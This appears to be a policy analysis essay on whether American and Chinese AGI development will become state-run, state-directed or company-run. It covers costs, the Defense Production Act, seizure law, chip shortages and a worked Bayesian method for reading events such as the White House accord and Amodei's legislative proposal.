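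The US government could afford $130 billion a year, but a new government laboratory with a Manhattan Project budget would start years behind companies that could outspend it. Meta plans to invest at least $135 billion for the year, and the other three companies plan to invest more. The government also has little experience of paying for AI on this scale. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, part of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025.

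Buying a leading developer would cost far more. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about half a trillion dollars in market value when its shares fell 13% after its latest results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. That implies it was still worth about $3.3 trillion, or a tenth of annual US output.

Private money may not stay this plentiful. Finance.ua reports that in the third quarter Amazon, Google and Meta together invested $45.2 billion more than their businesses generated in cash. A year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. The Italian site LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 and end the year with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. If lenders became less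 willing to fund them, the government could offer loans or guarantees with conditions that gave it influence over research plans. This would cost much less than buying the companies.

### Epoch's estimate of a national training run

Berg and Ho estimated that an American national project could manage a training run of up to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (individual calculations) by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times what GPT-4 took and 500 times the largest run they knew of in July 2025. They neither recommended nor predicted such a project.

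They reached it by two routes. In the first, the government spends 0.8% of GDP, which they give as Apollo's share at its peak, or $244 billion a year for three years. They assume that 80% of the money buys hardware and that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, starting from 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips do useful work 40% of the time, and less precise arithmetic doubles their speed:

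0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

In the second, the project takes over most of the AI chips that the United States was expected to have, based on Nvidia's sales trend. These would be equivalent to about 27 million Nvidia H100s, and using them all for 100 days would give about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho did not expect a lack of electricity to prevent a national project. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, but power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could concentrate much of that capacity in one place and use the Defense Production Act to give the project's orders priority. They thought a national project could bring AI training about two years ahead of the trend. Pooling existing chips without extra money would save about one year.

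The companies' spending plans have since exceeded the level the estimate assumed. If they spent $730 billion, the midpoint of their 2026 plans, on the formula's terms, one year's investment would buy about 1.15 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In Berg and Ho's estimate, reaching that amount took three years of Apollo-level spending. In practice, four rival companies own the hardware, and much of it serves paying customers. A government could now contribute more by concentrating the chips in one project than by adding money, but that would mean cutting those customers off.

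The deadline is also getting harder to meet. Berg and Ho assumed three years of investment, and a project that began in 2027 would have to rely mostly on chips that companies had already installed. They warned that researchers need time for smaller trial runs no matter how much money they have, and that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the chip supply just when the government most wanted chips.

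### Researchers can refuse

The main federal pay scale is capped at just under $200,000 a year. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The government salary would not persuade researchers to join the civil service, but patriotism might persuade some, as fear of Hitler persuaded physicists to join the Manhattan Project.

The government could avoid its own pay scale by keeping researchers employed by a contractor, as it did when the University of California ran Los Alamos. When a contract reimburses a company's costs, federal law caps reimbursement for each employee's pay at well under $1 million a year. But agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers, and the company can pay more from its own funds.

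Security clearances are a harder problem, because the government normally grants them only to US citizens, after investigations that can take months. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of top-tier AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied abroad are now US citizens, so these figures don't show how many researchers a clearance rule would exclude. Anyone excluded would be hard to replace, because the United States is becoming less able to attract foreign talent, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Hastings-Woodhouse's idea of keeping some teams outside the secure core would help only with research that doesn't require access to the models.

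Other people would qualify but not want to work for the government. The Constitution forbids forced labour, so the government couldn't make them without a draft. Staff's freedom to leave mattered at OpenAI in November 2023. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and did so, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the board had agreed to take him back.

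A government might do better than OpenAI's board, because OpenAI's staff could have moved to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and had the computing power they needed. If the government controlled most of the country's AI chips, researchers who resigned could not continue frontier work in the United States, though they could go abroad or give it up. The government would also need fewer researchers if AI systems took over more of the work, so a takeover that would fail for lack of staff in 2027 might succeed a few years later.

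### Protecting the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the RAND study that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, sets out five levels of security against theft, each corresponding to the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Resources behind a typical attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
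| 3 | Criminal gangs and company insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

At level 5, attackers can tamper with equipment before it arrives, recruit employees and exploit software flaws that nobody else has discovered. A company can't intercept a foreign spy agency's communications, and it can't investigate its own staff as thoroughly as a government can. Some of the hardware it would need isn't for sale. RAND concluded that level 5 security was out of reach in 2024 and would probably take years to achieve, with help from national security agencies.

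The government already gives thousands of private contractors this kind of help under the National Industrial Security Program. It sets the rules, vets the staff and inspects the buildings. But government custody does not guarantee safety. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency, and other attackers soon used them in the WannaCry attack.

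This autumn's spy scandal at Nvidia supports RAND's point about help. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted its chief executive. The board acted only after US intelligence officials had reached their own conclusions about the suspected agent. The scandal also concerned a chip supplier, and even a guarded AGI laboratory would depend on chip suppliers, so protecting only the laboratory would miss attacks of this kind.

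AI may also make RAND's table outdated, because its levels are based on the assumption that serious hacking requires many skilled people. If models such as Claude Mythos Preview can do much of that work, as Anthropic claims, a small gang could attempt attacks that used to require a state agency. Defenders would have the same models, but a thief needs to find only one serious flaw that they haven't fixed.

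### What the Defense Production Act allows

Ackerman's plan to seize the AI companies relies on the Defense Production Act, which gives the government less power than the plan requires. Under Title I, the president can make companies accept defence contracts and prioritise them over other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III lets the government expand industrial capacity with loans and purchases, and Title VII lets it collect information from industry. Title II once included the power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense explains.

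Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might use its power to allocate resources to claim so much computing capacity for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their owners, but the result could resemble nationalisation. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Current law lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, that national defence requires it, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. A 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would limit such control to one year, plus up to 180 days if the president personally told Congress that it was essential. This might be long enough for one very large training run but not for a lasting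 monopoly. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

A developer could also contest an order for its weights. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not normally supply, and a company that sells access to its models but never their weights could argue that this exception applies. The department could change the rules, but a court might then have to decide whether the Act covers such an order.

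The Act is also an unreliable basis for a project lasting several years, because it expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. It lapsed in October and November 2025. In December 2025 Congress extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), so any new use of its main powers after that date depends on another renewal. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that during a lapse agencies can't issue new priority contracts, although they can arguably still place orders under existing ones.

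### Seizure and compensation

In Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court limited the president's power to seize companies. President Truman feared that a strike would halt steel production during the Korean War and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Court ruled six to three that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. In a separate opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the president defies its wishes.

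Truman could have tried the requisition power in the Defense Production Act, which was still in force, but his lawyers called it too cumbersome for the emergency. Congress has since let that power expire, so a president who wanted to seize an AI company today could not use it unless Congress restored it. Congress's decision to let it expire would also count against the president on Jackson's scale.

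A court ruling against a government seizure might come too late to help an AI company. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills eight weeks after he ordered it, and the owners got their mills back. An AI developer's most valuable possession is its model weights, which officials could copy in an afternoon. If a court ordered officials to return the weights, it would be hard to verify that they had kept no copies.

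Congress could authorise a seizure, but the government would have to pay the "just compensation" that Porcaro mentions, even if it took possession of a business only briefly. In United States v. Pewee Coal (1951), the Supreme Court made the government cover some of a mine's losses from the months in 1943 when officials controlled it to avert a strike. The Court held in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) that trade secrets can also be property, so a developer could probably claim compensation for copied weights.

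Regulation is much cheaper than seizing a developer, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. When a rule reduces what a company can earn, courts weigh the damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the rule, and the government usually owes nothing. A law requiring permission for every large training run might cost taxpayers little.

Congress would have to pass that licensing law, fund a national project and restore the power to requisition property. It has created a state monopoly before, through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the government ownership of fissionable material and the plants that produced it. But the government had built those plants, so Congress did not have to take them from shareholders.

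### Beijing's shortage of chips

Legal limits hardly bind China's leaders. The constitution promises compensation when the state takes private property, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and could not stop its leaders the way the US Supreme Court stopped Truman's seizure of steel mills. A 2010 defence mobilisation law also lets the state requisition civilian resources.

Money is scarcer in China, which gives the state more influence. Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025, while the American total was more than 23 times as large. Stanford HAI notes that this understates Chinese spending, because government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. China's economy is worth roughly $20 trillion a year, so a programme on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost about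 $80 billion, more than six times the private investment in 2025. The investment figures exclude what Alibaba and ByteDance spend on their own data centres, but Beijing could still become the main funder of Chinese AI with a budget that would make Washington a minor funder of American AI.

Staff are also less of an obstacle in China. Chinese developers recruit mostly at home, so citizenship rules would exclude few of their staff, and the new travel limits make it harder for staff to leave. China would not run short of electricity either. Its spare generating capacity has never fallen below 80%, according to The Next Web (2026), whereas the American grid could be a bottleneck after decades of underinvestment.

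Chips are the constraint that a government can't quickly remove with money or orders. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of both advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell its most advanced chip-printing machines to China. Chinese factories have to use older machines, so each chip takes more steps to make and more chips come out defective. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, and the United States has restricted sales of that memory to China since 2024.

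Chessen and Martell think China can partly make up for this by using many older chips, getting more work out of each one and drawing on its abundant data. Cheap electricity helps, because older chips use more power for the same computation. But these methods help private companies as much as a state laboratory, so they don't settle who should run development.

A takeover would redistribute China's chips without producing any more. If five developers had equal shares, merging them would give one project five times the compute each had before. This could be decisive for a single large training run, although engineers would struggle to make Nvidia and Huawei chips work together in one system. The gain would come only once, and the country would lose four competing lines of research.

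China could also lose some of the compute it rents abroad after a merger. Large rentals at certain foreign data centres now require a US licence, and a private developer is more likely to benefit from one than a Chinese state AGI programme. The shortage of compute therefore gives Beijing a reason to decide which developers get domestically made chips, but also to leave those developers in private hands.

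### The form of control each constraint favours

| Constraint | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Company-run; state-directed if private finance runs short | State-directed or state-run |
| Staff | State-directed, with researchers still working for private employers | No strong preference |
| Security | State-directed or company-run, with government protection | Little pressure while developers publish their weights |
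| Law | State-directed, unless Congress authorises a takeover | No strong preference |
| Chips | Company-run, since the companies already have them | State-directed, with central allocation to private developers |

A war would remove some of the American constraints. Congress could restore the requisition power within days, borrow the money and leave compensation to the courts. It could even draft researchers, but unwilling scientists can obey every order and still contribute very little. A wartime government would therefore probably leave researchers at their companies and give the companies orders.

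China's position depends on how long its chip shortage lasts. If its factories made enough good chips, Beijing would have less need to ration them, but it would also no longer need private companies to rent computing power abroad.

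## What evidence would tell the views apart

Evidence favours one view over another only if it is more likely under the first view. A bigger federal budget for testing AI models would therefore be weak evidence, because officials would want more testers whether they meant to run laboratories themselves, direct private ones or only regulate them. An order from a federal laboratory for a million advanced chips to train its own general-purpose model would be much stronger evidence of a state-run programme. Such a programme would need an order like that, while a government that left development to companies would have little reason to place one.

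In statistics, a view's likelihood is the probability of seeing the evidence if that view is true. The ratio between likelihoods matters more than their size. An event that had a 90% chance of happening under every view should change nobody's mind, however dramatic it was.

The views also need to refer to the same date, since American development could be company-run in 2027 and state-run in 2030. The most useful date is the day a developer finishes training the first AGI, because control would matter most from then on.

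### Signs of who is in control

| Sign | Form it favours | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A budget line for a frontier training run | State-run if a government laboratory gets the money; state-directed if a contractor does | Supercomputer money that pays for weather forecasts or weapons simulations |
| Government custody of the weights | State-run if officials hold the only usable copy | A second copy for safety testing |
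| Legal power to stop internal training | State-directed, moderately | Strict safety regulation of private companies |
| Classified research at a developer | State-directed | Secret military additions to a finished model |
| Senior researchers who vanish from public work | State-run, or state-directed in secret | Commercial secrecy, travel limits or a new start-up |
| State purchases of compute | State-run if the chips are for training | Chips to run models that the government has bought |
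| Military command of development | State-run | An officer who manages deliveries while companies do the research |
| A developer that rejects officials' research priorities and suffers no penalty | Company-run | Priorities that officials didn't care much about |

A state has taken control of a model if the developer needs government permission to load the weights onto its own chips. A government copy of the weights is not enough to show this, because testers may need one even when the developer can still run, change and sell the model.

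A government that controls only releases may have no say over how a developer uses its models internally. Authority over internal training would give it that say, but a safety regulator might want this authority as much as a directing agency would. The reasons officials gave for their decisions would therefore be more informative than the authority itself. An agency would be regulating if it refused a training run because the developer couldn't contain the model, and directing if it approved the run on condition that the developer also built a model for the navy.

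A general in the organisation chart isn't enough to tell the views apart either. A general was chief operating officer of Operation Warp Speed, but the vaccine companies still did the research.

Several signs can come from a single decision. If Congress funded a training run, that decision would produce a budget line, a chip order and a building site. Counting them separately would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

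The forecast of two state-run programmes and the forecast that the rivals will organise differently differ in what they predict for China, so evidence from the United States can't tell them apart. If Washington set up a federal AGI laboratory and a later Chinese one had the same unusual feature, such as a civilian board with power to refuse training runs, that would be good evidence of imitation. It would be poor evidence if China only ordered more chips moved to one company, because Beijing already has its own reasons to ration chips.

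A treaty or contract that gave foreign governments a veto over training would indicate a shared project, probably with some of the weights or data centres abroad to make the veto effective. States running entirely separate projects could still issue joint statements and share safety tests.

### Why names and speeches count for little

A government can easily change a name. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" also gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of the new term. That deadline fell on 28 November. A definition could matter later if Congress attached legal duties to it, but by itself it gives officials no power over developers.

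Commentators also use "nationalize" loosely. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes Republicans as wanting to "nationalize" AI companies because they favour federal ownership stakes, while Ackerman uses the word for confiscation. A minority stake need not give the government control of the research plan, so nationalisation in the first sense could happen in full while companies still ran development.

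Politicians' statements are also weak evidence, because the same words can fit opposing views. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* reported that in September Trump claimed his government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He was arguing against new rules, so he had a reason to make the existing ones sound strong. A president who planned to direct the developers might have used the same words as a threat. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, told an interviewer that "the risk of not being first is high". Someone who believes that could want a government laboratory or want the government to leave the companies alone.

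Statements are better evidence when the speaker stands to lose something by making them. A company that asks the government to restrain it seems to meet this condition, but David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, disagrees. Ya Libnan reports that he called Amodei's latest proposals "regulatory capture" because big laboratories can absorb fixed costs that start-ups can't. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, which answers much of this objection. But it would restrict Anthropic's closest rivals as much as Anthropic, so the company has less to lose from requesting it than from promising to slow down alone.

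Laws, budgets and contracts take more effort to produce and to undo, and they usually leave texts that people can check.

### The American record since November 2025

The table applies the four questions about control to the main American events of the past year.

| Event | Who owns the compute and weights? | Who sets the research plan? | Who pays? | Who can stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
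| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Government, for much of its own platform | Government, for scientific work on the platform | Government, with private partners | Government, on the platform only |
| Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, early 2026 | Company | Company | Mostly private investors and customers | Company; the government could stop buying |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies | Companies | Companies | Companies |
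| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | No change | No change | No change | No known power of its own |
| Justice Department task force, October 2026 | No change | No change | No change | Prosecutors, if a company breaks the law |
| Amodei's proposal, 30 November 2026 | Companies | Companies, within limits set by officials | Companies | Government, for training, internal use and release |
| Accord deadlines, 3 December 2026 | Companies | Companies | Companies | Companies |

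Only the Genesis Mission involves state-run development, and it isn't aimed at AGI. Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025. Mondaq's *Genesis Catalyst* explains that the Energy Department must build a platform combining its supercomputers, secure cloud computing, federal data and AI models for particular scientific fields. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific and technological challenges, in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to show that the platform could work on one of them, if Congress provided the money.

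The order describes the Mission as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to the Hamiltonian Journal, but the two are organised differently. Pham complains in the journal that the Mission is a scientific platform for government laboratories and gives private companies no mechanism to scale up the work, so he recommends a separate consortium. He may be underrating the Mission's arrangements for companies, since Mondaq describes standard partnership agreements and rules for sharing data and models. But these arrangements don't let the Energy Department choose what OpenAI or Google trains next. The Mission would be strong evidence for a state-run programme if its budget included a frontier training run for a general-purpose model.

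The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how the US government reacted when a developer refused a demand. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded to use the model for all lawful purposes, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic still refused, so Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and the Pentagon applied the label, after which Anthropic sued.

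On balance, the dispute is slight evidence for company-run development. The government could have tried to make Anthropic train a version of Claude without the restrictions, which would have given officials a say in training. Instead it turned to other suppliers, as a dissatisfied customer would. But the label went further than a customer's boycott, because it also limited what defence contractors could do with Claude. If other developers now agree to military requests for fear of the same treatment, the dispute will have moved the industry towards state direction without a change in the law.

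June's export order against Anthropic's models was a more forceful act, and it too concerned access to finished models.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team and an outside auditor each check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee oversees both.

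The accord's first layer covers training, but the government does not supervise it. Each company monitors its own models, hires its own auditor and reports to its own board. As Business Standard notes, the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treats the accord as a light regulatory approach, and Trump said that AI firms should police themselves.

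On 3 December the White House and the companies added dates to the accord. According to CNA (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of the year. By then it should also have announced how it will implement controls to keep models out of systems they shouldn't access. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day. The dates make the accord easier to check but not enforceable, so a company that missed one would mainly risk damaging its reputation and annoying the president.

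The Super Intelligence Force has more powerful members. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, as members. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff and will consult companies and the public.

The White House has released little detail about the Force's powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the Force's reported charter gives it 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. It will also consider whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat,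 objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. Without a statute, the Force has no power to issue licences, though it can recommend a licensing scheme.

Its members do have powers from their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, Michael has influence over what the Pentagon researches, and Clayton heads the intelligence agencies. If they used these powers together to shape what a developer trained, that would be soft nationalisation. But a president who wanted only coordinated regulation would also bring these people together, so the membership list is weak evidence.

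The Justice Department's task force is weaker evidence still. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a memorandum of 13 October, made public on 5 November, that assigns the task force six coordinating tasks, none of which gives the department a role in development. They include organising the department's AI cases, recommending priorities for prosecutors and acting as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open investigations or bring charges, but the memorandum doesn't appear to require its approval. The task force also absorbs one from January 2026 that was meant to challenge state AI laws.

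Amodei's proposal would change far more if Congress adopted it. In June he wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of dangerous models (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block*). By 30 November he wanted it to be able to block training and internal use as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control of the overall pace.

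Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives more detail on the last two. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei prefers limits on capability to limits on compute. The agency would set thresholds that a model could not pass unless safety had improved to match, though he doesn't suggest values.

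Under these rules, officials would decide how capable the next model could be and how soon AI could help to build it, but the developer would still decide what kind of model to make. Judged by the four questions, American development would remain company-run, though under the strictest regulation the industry has faced. It would become state-directed if the agency used its vetoes to steer companies towards particular projects.

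Amodei is making a recommendation, and he opposes a general halt because he thinks authoritarian states would get ahead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). An effective ban would be a major exercise of state power, but it would be evidence against a state-run programme if it covered government laboratories as well as companies.

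### A worked update

A worked example can show the effect of a voluntary accord and a later law. Its starting probabilities, which are purely illustrative, are 10% that American development will be state-run when the first AGI arrives, 40% that it will be state-directed and 50% that it will be company-run.

Suppose the likelihood of a voluntary accord in 2026 was 0.3 if development will end up state-run, 0.5 if state-directed and 0.8 if company-run. The last figure is highest because officials who expect companies to stay in charge have the most use for companies' promises, but gradual state control could also begin with such promises. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching likelihood gives 0.03, 0.20 and 0.40. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.63, gives the new probabilities.

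Next, suppose Congress passes a law by the end of 2028 that lets the government block training runs. The likelihood of this might be 0.8 under state direction, because officials would need legal control over private developers. It might be 0.7 under the state-run view, because Congress could fund a government laboratory directly. Under the company-run view it might be 0.3, which is well above zero because a strict regulator could have this power too.

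| | State-run | State-directed | Company-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Likelihood of the accord | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| After the accord | 5% | 32% | 63% |
| Likelihood of the law | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| After the accord and the law | 7% | 53% | 40% |

The law more than reverses the accord's effect on state direction, but state-run development remains unlikely. This is reasonable, since a government that can stop private developers has less need to replace them.

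If 2028 ended without such a law, the same likelihoods would lower the probability of state-run development to about 3% and of state-directed development to 12%, leaving company-run development at 85%. On these figures, Congress has a 48% chance of passing the law. The probability of state direction would be 53% with the law and 12% without it, and the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 32%, the same as the starting probability. So someone who feels sure that future news will raise their estimate of state control should raise it now.

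The results depend heavily on the likelihoods. If the accord's likelihoods were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the probabilities after it would be 8%, 38% and 54%, close to where they started. People who disagree about the accord should therefore argue about how often governments on the way to taking control begin with voluntary promises, which the accord's text won't settle.

December's deadlines barely help distinguish the three views, because under any of them officials were likely to set dates for carrying out the accord once the companies had signed it.

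### How a secret programme would show

Large secret programmes usually leave some evidence, though one that left none would defeat this method. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. In early 1942 Flerov looked through foreign physics journals to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response and almost nothing new about fission from the leading researchers. He inferred that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

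He was right about the secrecy, because American physicists had been withholding papers on fission since 1940. The lack of papers alone would have been weak evidence, since the war had also moved many physicists to radar. But that would have reduced the number of papers across much of physics, whereas papers on fission in particular were missing from journals that were still appearing.

The same inference is much harder to make for AI because frontier developers already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so silence is likely whether or not a government project exists. An observer today would need a clearer sign, such as several senior specialists in one area leaving competing companies within a few months and then not appearing at any start-up, university or conference. Even that could mislead in China, where travel limits might keep researchers away from foreign conferences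 while they continue to work for the same employers.

Electricity use is harder to hide than people. An Nvidia H100 chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. A government could fit that into an existing industrial site or military base. The national training run in Berg and Ho's estimate would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than 50 times as much. It would require power lines, substations and probably gas turbines that satellites could photograph and that local officials would have to plan for.

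Chip orders would also reveal a large programme. With so few suppliers, an order for millions of chips would probably appear in a supplier's accounts or delay deliveries to other customers. The government could hide its name by ordering through a cloud company, but that company's other customers might wonder where the chips had gone.

Published budget totals are a further check in the United States. The country spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence, and an AGI project on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost about $130 billion a year, so the government could not hide it in the secret budget. The Manhattan Project was easier to hide because wartime army spending was enormous and few members of Congress knew what they were funding. When Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into war spending, asked about the project's plant in Washington state in 1943, the war secretary persuaded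 him to drop the matter.

A secret takeover of an existing developer would be the hardest case to detect. Officials could direct a classified training run using the chips, buildings and electricity supply already in place, and the same people would go to the same offices. Outsiders might notice job advertisements requiring security clearances, secure rooms in the company's buildings or an unexplained shortage of capacity for paying customers, but an ordinary defence contract could also produce each of these signs.

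Anthropic's stock market debut in November may help a little, because listed companies must tell investors about important contracts and risks. But American securities law lets officials exempt companies from some record-keeping duties on national security grounds. In 2006 President Bush delegated the president's role in those exemptions to the director of national intelligence, the post Clayton now holds.

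A lack of visible construction is good evidence against a secret frontier-scale government programme, but poor evidence against a small government laboratory or a quiet arrangement with one company. Suppose, again for illustration, that someone starts with a 5% probability that a secret programme exists. If it were a frontier-scale programme with an 80% chance of leaving visible signs, finding none would reduce the probability to about 1%. If it were a small laboratory or a quiet arrangement, with only a 20% chance of leaving signs, the probability would still be about 4%.

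### Forecasts of nationalisation

The most useful published numbers are still those from Anderson-Samways and Delaney's exercise, although its milestone would probably come before AGI. Of the 34% that participants gave to a government-led project, 11 percentage points went to a government laboratory or a nationalised or legally compelled company. Those are roughly the state-run cases, so the worked update's starting figure of 10% is close to the participants' 11%.

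Consortia and contractors made up the other 23 points. The update's 40% for state-directed development is higher, but it also covers cases where officials steer companies through licences and regulation without leading a project. The exercise gave no separate figure for those cases.

A forecast that predicts only "nationalisation", without saying what would count, is much less helpful for telling the views apart. Tech Times described a "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares, with Anthropic staying out. If the fund went ahead, one forecaster could claim that nationalisation had begun and another that nothing important had changed.

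Better questions would specify a power and a date, so that forecasters could answer them without agreeing on what nationalisation means. For example, will any federal agency have the legal power to stop a private company's training run by the end of 2028? Will the federal government spend more than $10 billion in a single year on training general-purpose models that it owns? The first question would distinguish light regulation from something stricter, and the second would identify a state-run programme.

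### Dates to watch

| Date | Event | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Companies due to have internal teams and external auditors; Congress due to finish its defence bill | Government selection of the auditors, which would favour more state control |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards due | Standards that give officials access during training |
| About 1 February 2027 | Super Intelligence Force's report and the president's budget request due | A call for federal control of training, or money for it |
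| End of 2028 | Last date in Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project | No project by then, which would refute the forecast |

The defence bill may contain three export proposals, which The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes as closer tracking of AI chips sold abroad, tighter limits on chipmaking equipment for China and an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Amodei and OpenAI both support them. The proposals would affect how many chips Chinese developers could get, but they are nearly useless for predicting how the United States would organise its AGI work, because Washington would want to keep chips from China whoever ran American laboratories.

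The Force's deadline is 120 days from Trump's announcement on 4 October, but the report could come later if the count began with the charter. By law, the president must also send Congress a budget request by the first Monday in February, which in 2027 is the 1st, though presidents often miss the date. A report that recommended only a duty to notify the government of breaches would be only slight evidence for company-run development, since officials have been considering that duty from the start. A recommendation to license training runs would be evidence for state direction, particularly if the budget included staff to review research plans. A budget request for tens of billions of dollars to train a general-purpose model at the Energy Department's laboratories would be the first substantial American evidence for a state-run programme, even before Congress decided whether to fund it.
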